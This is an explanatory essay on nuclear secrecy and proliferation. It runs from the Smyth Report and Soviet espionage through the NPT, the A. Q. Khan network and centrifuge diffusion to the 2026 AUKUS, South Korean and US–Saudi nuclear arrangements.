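Smyth wanted to publish because citizens would have to make decisions about the bomb and needed enough information to make them wisely, as he wrote in a passage that the University of Utah Library quotes. Groves wanted to set a limit on disclosure. Von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, quotes the preface, in which Groves describes the report as containing all the scientific information the government could release without harming national security. Scientists returning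 to their universities would thus know what they could discuss.

Publication was a close decision. Groves, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and others argued about it four days before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to notes in *Documents from Restricted Data*. British representatives, whose consent the Quebec Agreement required, strongly resisted. President Truman made the final decision after the bombing of Nagasaki.

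Censors left basic nuclear physics in the Smyth Report but removed most of the engineering. According to *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012), they cut the material on metallurgy, chemistry and ordnance (the work of making a bomb explode) from the chapter on Los Alamos. The published report does not mention implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze plutonium, as in the Nagasaki bomb. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the result "brilliantly misleading" because it made readers think physics was the hard part. Bernstein disagrees, pointing to the report's long discussion of the enormous effort needed to produce plutonium.

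Soviet bomb designers read the Smyth Report (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023, *Roundtable Review 15-11*). It may have helped them avoid some dead ends by showing which production methods had worked. But they also had spies, so nobody can tell how much they learned from the report alone.

### Openness, materials or secrecy

Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark and seen the American project, made the main early case for openness. In a July 1944 memorandum, he called the idea of continued secrecy a fallacy and asked for openness. He later argued that only a free exchange of information could prevent a deadly arms race. He hoped the Soviet Union would come to see the bomb as a common danger if its allies told it about the weapon before using it. He met both Roosevelt and Churchill but persuaded neither of them.

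Bush reached a similar position for more practical reasons. In a letter to Truman in September 1945, he wrote that the real secrets of the bomb lay in its construction and manufacture, and proposed sharing only scientific knowledge. He argued that the Soviet Union would get much of that knowledge through spying anyway, while the United States would learn little from Soviet science if both sides closed their laboratories. Keeping science from the Russians, he added, would also mean keeping it from most American scientists. Bush told those who thought sharing would throw away an advantage in negotiations that there was "no powder in the gun", since the United States could not use the threat and everyone knew it.

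Five consultants to the State Department, including Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, wrote the fullest American plan. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) published it as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and they argued that secret national programmes would be "a constant source of fear, incitement and friction". They proposed controlling materials instead. Every bomb needs uranium or thorium, and rich deposits are rare, so an international authority would run the mines and the most dangerous plants. If a country then opened its own mine, that would warn the others, whatever purpose it gave for the uranium.

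Oppenheimer and the other consultants accepted that sharing any American knowledge, even the theory, could help a rival make weapons sooner. They proposed releasing information in stages as the new authority took shape. Truman's government submitted a revised version of their proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

Defenders of secrecy had a better argument than their opponents often admitted. Many scientists said that the only real secret was that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. Wellerstein explains that Groves and other well-informed generals did not expect to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union forever. They wanted to make a Soviet bomb slower and more expensive to build, and thought that written details of industrial tricks would save a rival a lot of work. Because they valued any delay, showing that the monopoly would end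 did not refute their case.

Groves was less successful at judging how long the delay would last. In November 1945 he told the Senate that the Soviet Union, working in complete secrecy, would probably need closer to 20 years than 15 to build a bomb. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, writing in 1946, estimated five years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Gordin, who compared American forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, found that people with more access to secrets tended to make longer and less accurate ones. Groves knew, for example, that a trust set up by the Allies held 97% of the world's known uranium, but he underestimated how hard Stalin would push to find more.

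Secrecy contributed to these errors because it made it hard for people who knew about uranium, Soviet science or American industry to combine what they knew. As a result, American officials were unsure how much secrecy was delaying other countries.

The uranium monopoly also partially tests the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium. Its scientists had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, estimated that this saved a year in building their first reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, and by 1951 some 200,000 people were mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Denying materials slowed the programme noticeably but could not stop a state that controlled so much territory. The plan's consultants had wanted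 an international authority to control all the deposits, which nobody has tried.

When Holloway began researching the Soviet programme, he shared Bohr's view that openness might have prevented the race, but he later concluded that Stalin would have wanted a bomb in any case. Rindzevičiūtė also thinks it very unlikely that Moscow would have accepted international control in the 1940s. Holloway still believes that Truman should have told Stalin about the bomb and proposed talks on controlling it when they met at Potsdam in July 1945. Stalin already knew about it from spies, so Truman would have given away little and might have reduced the mistrust that followed. But Holloway concedes that Stalin could have taken such a statement as a threat.

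### How much time the spies saved

Fuchs and other agents gave the Soviet Union a fairly complete account of implosion. They also reported that plutonium from reactors undergoes some spontaneous fission, a problem that Soviet physicists could not have discovered themselves because they had no plutonium samples. The first Soviet bomb followed the American plutonium design.

Estimates of the time saved vary:

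- Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's research, gives 1951 or 1952 as the likely date of a Soviet bomb without any intelligence. That puts the saving at roughly one and a half to three years.
- History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.
- A book review published by the CIA calls the 1949 test "the direct result" of spying on the Manhattan Project, which implies a larger effect but gives no figure.

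These estimates also indicate how long better secrecy could have delayed the Soviet test. If spying saved two years, keeping the spies out would have delayed the test by about that long. The CIA review's wording seems too strong, because the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium, and the spies helped much less with that than with the design. Kurchatov originally planned to finish a bomb in 1947, but production problems, including a year in which the first plutonium reactor was shut down, helped push the date back. If the designers would have been waiting for plutonium anyway, having the design early saved less time than it seems to.

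Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure precisely how much time stolen information saved the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists did not fully trust the information and repeated the work to check it. Kurchatov could not tell most of them where the ideas came from, and many believed that another Soviet group had found the answers first.

Information also had little effect until someone decided to use it. The MAUD report reached Moscow in 1941, yet in May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it. The bombing showed that an atomic bomb could be built, which nobody could now dismiss as disinformation, but it was also a threat. Stalin might have responded as quickly to the power the bomb gave the United States even if Soviet scientists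 had proved years earlier that one was possible.

### What one case can establish

No country offers a clean comparison between secrecy and openness. Germany didn't have the graphite figure, but it had no serious bomb programme either. The Soviet Union had both spies and excellent physicists, and Britain had people who had already done the work. Historians can therefore estimate the effect of one missing fact or one spy more confidently than the effect of secrecy as a whole.

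The case shows that withholding one measurement can mislead a capable rival even when the general idea is public. It gives less support to the idea that secrecy can hold back a determined great power for decades. Even by the higher estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union, tighter secrecy would have extended the American monopoly only from four years to about seven.

Whether such a delay makes anyone safer depends on how people use it. Holloway found that the American and Soviet governments held no substantive talks about the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946, when United Nations negotiations began. That period was a fifth of the American monopoly.

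Conditions in 1939 and 1940 were also unusually favourable to secrecy. Very few laboratories could do the crucial experiments, and the fall of France in 1940 persuaded scientists who normally opposed censorship to accept it. Anyone who learned the secret still needed uranium and a huge industry to use it. The same leaks would have helped a rival catch up much more if the technology had needed little besides knowledge.

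## What followed when nuclear technology was shared under licence?

Once the Soviet Union and Britain had their own bombs, the United States had less to gain from keeping reactor technology secret. From the mid-1950s, the United States and other suppliers offered civilian nuclear help to countries that accepted limits on its use. Most recipients never built a weapon. But India made its first nuclear explosive with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, and Pakistan enriched uranium using designs stolen from a European consortium. Researchers still disagree about how much licensed help contributed to proliferation, mainly because countries that want a bomb have more reason to ask for help.

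### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers donate uranium to a new international agency, which would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. The proposal became known as Atoms for Peace. The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it never became a large supplier of uranium. Most help passed directly between governments. The United States signed agreements with dozens of countries, supplied small research reactors and trained foreign scientists. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, the nuclear powers presented reactor research that they had kept secret.

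India's case showed how weak the early conditions on nuclear assistance could be. Canada supplied a research reactor, which started up in 1960, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the terms did not provide for inspections. In May 1974, India set off a nuclear device containing plutonium from the reactor. It said it had kept its promise because the explosion was peaceful.

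By then the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, had set stricter conditions for its members, but India had refused to join. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the only ones that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology and to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. The five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

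The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban enrichment or reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel), although either can produce material for a bomb. A country can therefore acquire most of what it needs for a weapon without breaking the treaty, then withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

India's 1974 nuclear test prompted seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, to start meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its voluntary guidelines fill some of the gaps in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

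| Arrangement | What suppliers may share | What they withhold or require |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace agreements, from 1955 | Reactors, fuel, training and declassified research | Weapon designs stay secret. Recipients promise peaceful use, usually with checks on the supplied items. |
| Nonproliferation Treaty, in force from 1970 | Any technology for peaceful use, including enrichment | Members may not help a non-nuclear state make weapons. Such states accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. |
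| Suppliers Group guidelines, published in 1978 | Items on an agreed list, if the recipient accepts safeguards on them | Suppliers show restraint over enrichment and reprocessing. |
| Changes of 1992 | Listed items, now including dual-use equipment | Non-nuclear states must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material to receive reactors and fuel. |
| Changes of 2011 | Enrichment and reprocessing technology, though members discourage its transfer | The recipient needs a stronger inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, or a comparable arrangement. |

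Standard safeguards work mainly by accounting. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none is missing. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb. Accounting can detect when declared material is diverted but is poor at finding a secret plant. In the early 1990s inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large undeclared weapons programme.

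The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against proliferation, 144 states have ratified such a protocol. The protocol lets inspectors visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, and request access to undeclared sites. It is a better check on know-how than standard safeguards because a country can practise making centrifuges without using uranium.

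Suppliers can add their own terms. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act sets nine conditions for cooperation with another country. For example, the partner needs American consent before it enriches or reprocesses material obtained under the agreement. If the partner explodes a nuclear device, the United States can demand the return of whatever it supplied. The partner could then lose a reactor or its fuel, but it would keep its trained staff.

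### Four studies and their results

Political scientists have studied whether nuclear assistance leads to weapons. Their results look contradictory, partly because they measured different kinds of assistance.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon design, enrichment or reprocessing. Comparing countries over the second half of the twentieth century, he found that those that received such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but he did not find the same for ordinary civilian help. He argues that sensitive help lets a country skip the hardest technical steps.

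Kroenig lists 14 transfers to 12 recipients between 1958 and 2002. Four of the recipients (China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) acquired nuclear weapons. Only six of the more than 150 other countries that could have built a bomb did so. The raw rate is therefore about 33% for recipients and under 4% for everyone else. But the difference depends on very few cases, and one of the four is doubtful. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, points out that North Korea's first test used plutonium, whereas Pakistan's help was for enriching uranium.

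In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied civilian nuclear cooperation using more than 2,000 agreements signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced military threats. Even help that suppliers regarded as harmless, such as training scientists or building research reactors, was associated with proliferation. Fuhrmann argues that civilian projects give a country experts and equipment that make a weapons programme cheaper, so leaders who later feel threatened are more tempted to start one.

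The journal *International Security* printed several replies in 2010. Kroenig argued that the danger came from sensitive help rather than civilian cooperation in general. Christoph Bluth, a specialist in international security, doubted that the statistics showed a causal link. Fuhrmann defended his result, arguing that ordinary cooperation also builds knowledge that a weapons programme can use. India obtained its plutonium from a research reactor, which supports Fuhrmann's argument. But the great majority of countries that signed civilian agreements never tried to build a bomb, so even a large relative increase in risk leaves the risk for a typical recipient small.

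Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) examined aid from the IAEA itself, whose Technical Cooperation programme gives members training, equipment and advice as part of what the treaty promised them. Using data on projects since 1972, they found that countries that received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel, and includes the steps that matter most for a bomb. The result does not apply to the agency's work on cancer treatment or crops. It is still awkward for the treaty's supporters, because the agency that inspects for weapons programmes may also have made some of them cheaper.

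Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without such programmes. Miller accepts that an energy programme increases a country's technical ability to build a bomb, but argues that it also has two political effects. It attracts attention, so other governments are more likely to notice secret weapons work. It also makes sanctions more painful, because a country with foreign-supplied reactors could lose its fuel and part of its electricity.

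Miller and Fuhrmann could both be largely right. A research reactor and a few hundred trained physicists give a country knowledge without making it depend much on anyone, whereas a fleet of power reactors makes it depend on its suppliers for decades. The early years of cooperation would then be the most dangerous, because the country has already learned a lot but would lose little if its suppliers cut it off.

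### Countries that want a bomb ask for help

All these studies have a selection problem. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors and training, so the help and the weapons programme may appear together even if the help made no difference.

Suppose 10 of 100 countries want a bomb. Suppliers help eight of those ten and 20 of the other 90. Half of the countries that want a bomb start a weapons programme, whether or not anyone helps them, and no other country does. Four of the 28 countries that received help start a programme (14%), compared with one of the 72 that received none (1.4%). Help appears to multiply the risk by ten, although in this example it has no effect.

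Statistical controls for things like wealth and military disputes remove some of this bias, but ambition is hard to measure because governments hide it. Suppliers' motives add to the problem. In other work, Kroenig found that countries tend to give sensitive help to states that share an enemy with them, and Fuhrmann found a similar pattern in civilian cooperation. A state with a powerful enemy already has more reason to want a bomb.

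Selection can also make nuclear assistance look safer than it is. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to South Korea, which was then pursuing a bomb. If suppliers often refuse the customers they most suspect, the countries that do get help will be less likely than most to seek a bomb, and a low rate of proliferation among them would not show that suppliers could safely help everyone.

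The treaty's effect is similarly hard to judge, because countries with no interest in nuclear weapons lose little by joining. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to adjust for this and still found that members were less likely to pursue weapons. Their finding is better evidence than a count of members without bombs, although the adjustment again requires assumptions about what governments privately wanted.

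The effects may also have changed over time. Kaplow (2024) trained statistical models of proliferation on one period, tested how well they predicted other periods, and found that the causes of proliferation had shifted. An average for 1950 to 2000 combines the years before the treaty, when suppliers attached few conditions, with the years after Iraq, when they attached many, so it may be a poor guide to an agreement signed in 2026.

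The evidence best supports the narrow claim that help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design is more dangerous than help with power reactors. Studies by Kroenig and by Brown and Kaplow both suggest this, despite using different data, and there is a plausible reason for it. It remains uncertain whether ordinary cooperation causes proliferation.

### How Khan took designs from a licensed consortium

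Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. Their consortium, Urenco, is a good example of controlled dissemination because three friendly governments shared one of the most sensitive civilian technologies under a treaty and withheld it from everyone else.

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, took a job with a Dutch engineering firm that worked for the consortium's Dutch partner. In 1974 the firm sent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo to help translate German documents about a newer centrifuge. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious of Khan and warned his employers. Khan left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with design information and knowledge of the parts suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds.

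A. Q. Khan, who leaked Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan, worked for a subcontractor. Urenco's licensed partners were three governments, but far more people could leak its designs. Khan's list of suppliers was also useful because export controls in the 1970s covered complete centrifuges better than their components, so Pakistan could buy many of the parts openly in Europe.

From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Montgomery argues that this leak slowed its recipients down, contrary to the usual view that it proves one leak can spread a weapon to several countries. The plans were incomplete, contained errors and described a design that Urenco had already abandoned. They also left out the tacit knowledge of why the designers had chosen particular materials and tolerances. Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge to build the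 stolen one. By one estimate that Montgomery cites, Pakistan's machine took six years to develop, compared with an average of two for countries that designed simpler ones themselves.

Iran and Libya had the same trouble with worn parts and a poor design. Khan said that they lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and technical know-how. The shared design also helped Western intelligence agencies, because each customer needed similar parts. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked a shipment of centrifuge parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and intercepted it. Libya gave up its programme that December. Montgomery adds that knowledge of the design later helped to sabotage Iran's centrifuges.

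Montgomery's argument is persuasive for Libya, which paid a lot for equipment it could hardly use, but weaker for the other countries. Pakistan enriched uranium for weapons with machines descended from the stolen designs. North Korea chose a better Pakistani design, probably made the parts at home by 2009 and, as Montgomery accepts, used it to enlarge its arsenal. Moreover, the leak slowed a country down only if that country would otherwise have built a simpler centrifuge. Iran or Libya might instead have given up, or never started.

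Even by Montgomery's account, much of the protection came from things other than controls on know-how: the recipients' lack of skill, and the agencies that watched the network for years before closing it.

### A bargain between rivals

The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty is usually described as an exchange between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) think a deal between the two superpowers mattered more.

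Both superpowers had an interest in preventing other states, including their own allies, from getting nuclear weapons. But if the United States had pressed West Germany to give up the option of a bomb while the Soviet Union let its own allies build one, the United States would have weakened its side and angered an ally. Each superpower was therefore willing to restrain its allies only if the other did the same. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the two coordinate this pressure, much as companies in a cartel agree not to undercut each other. Civilian help and security guarantees made the arrangement easier for other states to accept, and the threat of punishment discouraged them from breaking it.

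Coe and Vaynman's account explains some facts that would be puzzling if the treaty were a fair exchange. Nearly every country remains a member, although the recognised nuclear powers have never disarmed. The Soviet Union also joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War, when it was competing with the United States almost everywhere else. But the account explains less about countries such as Sweden, which belonged to neither bloc and gave up its own weapons research in the 1960s. It also doesn't rule out the usual explanation, because many governments may have joined the treaty to stop their neighbours from getting a bomb.

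Kaplow (2022) found some support for that second motive. In data from 1968 to 2010, treaty members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations recently. Members seem to treat the treaty as a promise to one another, though they might also take violations as a sign that the great powers had stopped enforcing it.

Excluded states have long complained that the treaty is discriminatory. India objected in the 1960s that it would stop new countries from getting weapons while doing little about existing arsenals. After India's 1998 tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*. Many developing countries that joined the treaty also object to the Suppliers Group. In their view, the treaty promised them peaceful technology, and a self-appointed group of exporters then added conditions they had never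 agreed to.

Defenders reply that a treaty open to all nuclear-armed states on equal terms would have rewarded each country that newly acquired nuclear weapons. That is a serious argument, but the suppliers undermined it in 2008, when they exempted India from the rule requiring safeguards on all its nuclear material. India had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons, yet it now had access to civilian technology that other countries had given up weapons to obtain. The American government had hoped for reactor sales, but according to the Arms Control Association, no American company has sold India a reactor since.

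### Submarines for Australia and South Korea

Inspectors must usually be able to check all of a non-nuclear state's nuclear material. Under Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement, however, a state can withdraw material from normal inspections for a military use other than weapons, such as powering a submarine, if it makes an arrangement with the IAEA. For decades no non-nuclear state used this provision.

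In September 2021 the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS partnership. American and British naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. The partners plan to deliver the fuel inside sealed reactors that need no refuelling during the submarine's life, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Australia would thus learn to operate the reactors without learning how to make their fuel.

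China has objected at the IAEA that the transfer of nuclear material under AUKUS amounts to proliferation. The dispute was continuing in September 2026, when the transfer was again on the agenda of the agency's board. Britain replied on behalf of the three partners in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026).

South Korea has now followed. It had wanted such submarines for about 20 years, but the United States had refused for fear of proliferation (Dingwall, *The U.S. ally getting nuclear submarines with no AUKUS deal*, 2026). President Trump agreed in October 2025. In September 2026 South Korea told the IAEA that it wanted to consult on an Article 14 arrangement, according to Yonhap's *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

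On 6 November, South Korea's defence procurement agency approved a strategy for building its first nuclear submarine, which it plans to deploy in the late 2030s. South Korea still has no agreement with the United States on fuel. Bahk (2026), in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, reports that the two governments had held only one consultation at vice-ministerial level. A South Korean official cited AUKUS as a precedent for a separate military agreement. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may also lead to closer scrutiny in Congress.

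In 2015 Kaplow argued that a country that used the submarine exemption would practically be admitting to a weapons programme, which made it a poor route to a bomb. He also warned that once one country had used it openly, others would find it easier to follow. The first argument now looks weak, because Australia and South Korea have both announced plans for nuclear-powered submarines and most governments have not treated them as would-be nuclear powers. The warning about precedent looks sound. Kaplow suggested a voluntary arrangement that would let inspectors track the fuel. How closely Australia and South Korea come to that depends on terms they have yet to settle with the IAEA.

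The South Korean case may matter more for the spread of know-how than the Australian one, because Australia would receive finished reactors, while South Korea has a large nuclear industry and intends to build its own submarines. Bahk reports that Trump has also supported South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civilian purposes, though this would require separate agreements. The United States worked to keep both technologies from South Korea in the 1970s.

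### The Saudi agreement

The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under a civilian nuclear agreement, but the agreement it signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 could lead it to do so.

The agreement lasts 30 years and allows American companies to sell reactors, fuel and related technology. It also provides for a two-year study of whether enriching uranium in Saudi Arabia would make commercial sense. If both governments then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could host enrichment up to 5%, the usual level for reactor fuel, and up to 20% after a further study. Reaching 20% takes most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. The text rules out giving Saudi Arabia centrifuge designs.

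One option is a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run while keeping Saudi staff away from the machines, so that Saudi Arabia would get the fuel without the know-how. The Arms Control Association doubts that this would work for long. Saudi regulators might need details of the plant to license it, and Saudi Arabia would have to describe it to the IAEA. A future Saudi government could also seize it. Khan's theft lends some support to these doubts, because he got his access through translation work. But his job brought him close to the technology, which a black box is meant to prevent.

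Critics object even more to the inspection terms. The agreement does not require the Additional Protocol. A separate US–Saudi arrangement would let the IAEA inspect sites at 24 hours' notice, but only those that take part in the cooperation. The Arms Control Association reads the text as giving inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites elsewhere in the country. If that is correct, the arrangement guards well against misuse of American equipment but poorly against a secret plant built by people who have learned from working with that equipment.

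This worries critics partly because of what Saudi leaders have said. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told an interviewer that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". In its own assessment, the American government called such statements concerning but gave more weight to Saudi Arabia's repeated commitments to the treaty. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the agreement upheld "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation", as Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*.

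Supporters mainly argue that refusal would not stop Saudi Arabia. As a member of the treaty, it already has a legal right to enrich under safeguards. Zengerle (2026) reports in *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* that Jim Risch, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and other supporters said Saudi Arabia would turn to China if the United States refused. The superpowers that Coe and Vaynman describe solved this problem by agreeing to hold back together. If American officials no longer expect China to hold back, they have less reason to do so themselves.

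The Arms Control Association replies that China and Russia belong to the Suppliers Group too, and that neither has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology despite existing cooperation. Russia's nuclear company also prefers to sell fuel for the life of its reactors, which a Saudi enrichment plant would make harder. This suggests that the supporters overstate the danger of refusing, at least for enrichment. A Chinese or Russian reactor is much more likely, since Saudi Arabia has already invited companies from both countries to bid.

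Supporters have a better argument if press reports about the remaining terms are accurate. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia must wait ten years before building an enrichment plant alone or with another country. That would be a real concession, because Saudi Arabia has a legal right to start now. But the published text does not contain this condition, and two side letters to the agreement remain secret.

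Trump sent the nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress on 24 August 2026. It would take effect after 90 days of congressional session unless both houses passed a resolution against it, which Trump could veto. On 8 December the Senate voted 50 to 49 not to take up such a resolution. Three Republicans sided with the Democrats. The agreement was then due to take effect on 14 December, according to Inquisitr's *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49* (2026).

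The U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal may still not lead to much trade. Trump said in July that it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The text has no such condition, but White House officials have repeated it, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The sponsors of the Senate resolution also plan to return to the issue when the Democrats take control of Congress, which could add conditions to any exports.

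Other countries in the region have an interest in the result. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its own agreement with the United States, which American officials called the "gold standard". The United States also promised that no other country in the Middle East would get more favourable terms, and that the Emirates could ask to renegotiate if one did.

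## Can states build the technology without being told how?

Refusing to share enrichment technology achieves less if the excluded country can develop it alone. Thirteen countries have built enrichment plants without outside help, and in the 1960s a few newly trained American physicists designed a workable bomb from public sources. But countries with detailed plans of someone else's bomb still needed years to copy it, and most weapons programmes that began after 1970 failed. Withholding know-how probably delays a well-run industrial state by a few years and can delay a badly run one by much longer.

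### Centrifuges in twenty countries

The basic uranium centrifuge dates from the 1960s. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly every state could now build one without foreign help or export-controlled items. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied 21 centrifuge programmes in 20 countries, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, and drew on formerly secret American and British government studies.

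Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty countries built enrichment plants without outside help, and that several others could have. By a different measure, quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), fourteen countries managed with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Kemp thought many or most developing countries could now match those resources. Simple machines took an average of two years to develop.

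Kemp's explanation is that the task has stayed the same while ordinary industry has improved. In the 1950s, building a centrifuge required the best engineering and manufacturing tools available. Kemp told MIT News in a *3 Questions* interview that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

Every country in the study had a centrifuge programme, so the study cannot show how many others considered one and decided it was too difficult. A country that has built a working centrifuge also still has much to do before it can produce a useful amount of bomb material. Acton estimates in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen designs.

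Kemp concluded that policy should shift from controlling technology to changing states' motives. Governments would try to ease the security threats that lead states to want a bomb, and to make having one a source of shame rather than prestige. The best evidence for this approach is that most countries with the technical ability to build a bomb have not done so, which suggests that technology is not the main obstacle. Italy and Sweden, for example, both developed centrifuges on their own but never built a bomb.

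Motives can be hard to change, however, and Kemp accepts that isolated states such as North Korea are difficult cases. Kemp also does not want to abolish supply-side controls, which still make high-performance centrifuges harder to build and hinder other ways of making bomb material.

### What American officials expected secrecy to gain

The American studies put figures on the value of know-how. Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, estimated in 1960 how long different kinds of country would need to produce highly enriched uranium with centrifuges. It revised the figures in 1964, after building its own machines, and this time gave separate estimates for countries that knew about American work. National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, lists the results:

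| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Could not do it | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

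According to the 1964 figures, keeping American work secret would delay Sweden by three years and Brazil by two. The forecasts may have been too cautious, since Kemp's average for a simple machine was two years. However, Union Carbide was estimating the time for a whole plant.

In Union Carbide's own project, a team of no more than 15 people learned to make all the parts and ran a group of connected centrifuges within 15 months. The team built on the work of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge programme as a prisoner. The Commission hired him in 1958 to reproduce the machine at the University of Virginia. The project therefore shows how fast a small team can work when it can learn from someone who has already done the job. Restrictions on know-how are meant to prevent that kind of learning.

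The United States could not have kept centrifuge technology secret on its own. West Germany and the Netherlands were openly developing centrifuges for commercial use. One official at the Commission thought the Germans were slightly ahead and that 20 to 30 other countries had the necessary skills. The Commission wanted the Germans and the Dutch to classify their latest work. Philip Farley, who advised the secretary of state on atomic energy, expected the Germans to resist, because secrecy could "raise suspicions" among their neighbours that they were working on a bomb.

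### Three physicists and the public literature

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without secret information, to see how far outsiders could get. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the analysts' term for the unknown number of countries that might follow the first nuclear powers.

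The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers. They had to communicate in writing with the committee that supervised them, so that nobody's reaction could reveal that they were on the right track. The project took three years instead of the planned one, and National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified records of it. The physicists chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. Two critics at the laboratory pointed out that a real government might have preferred quick results. Afterwards, a laboratory official told the physicists that their bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

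They had two advantages over the designers of the first bomb. They could draw on nearly twenty years of published research in nuclear physics and related fields, and they knew that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not been sure of.

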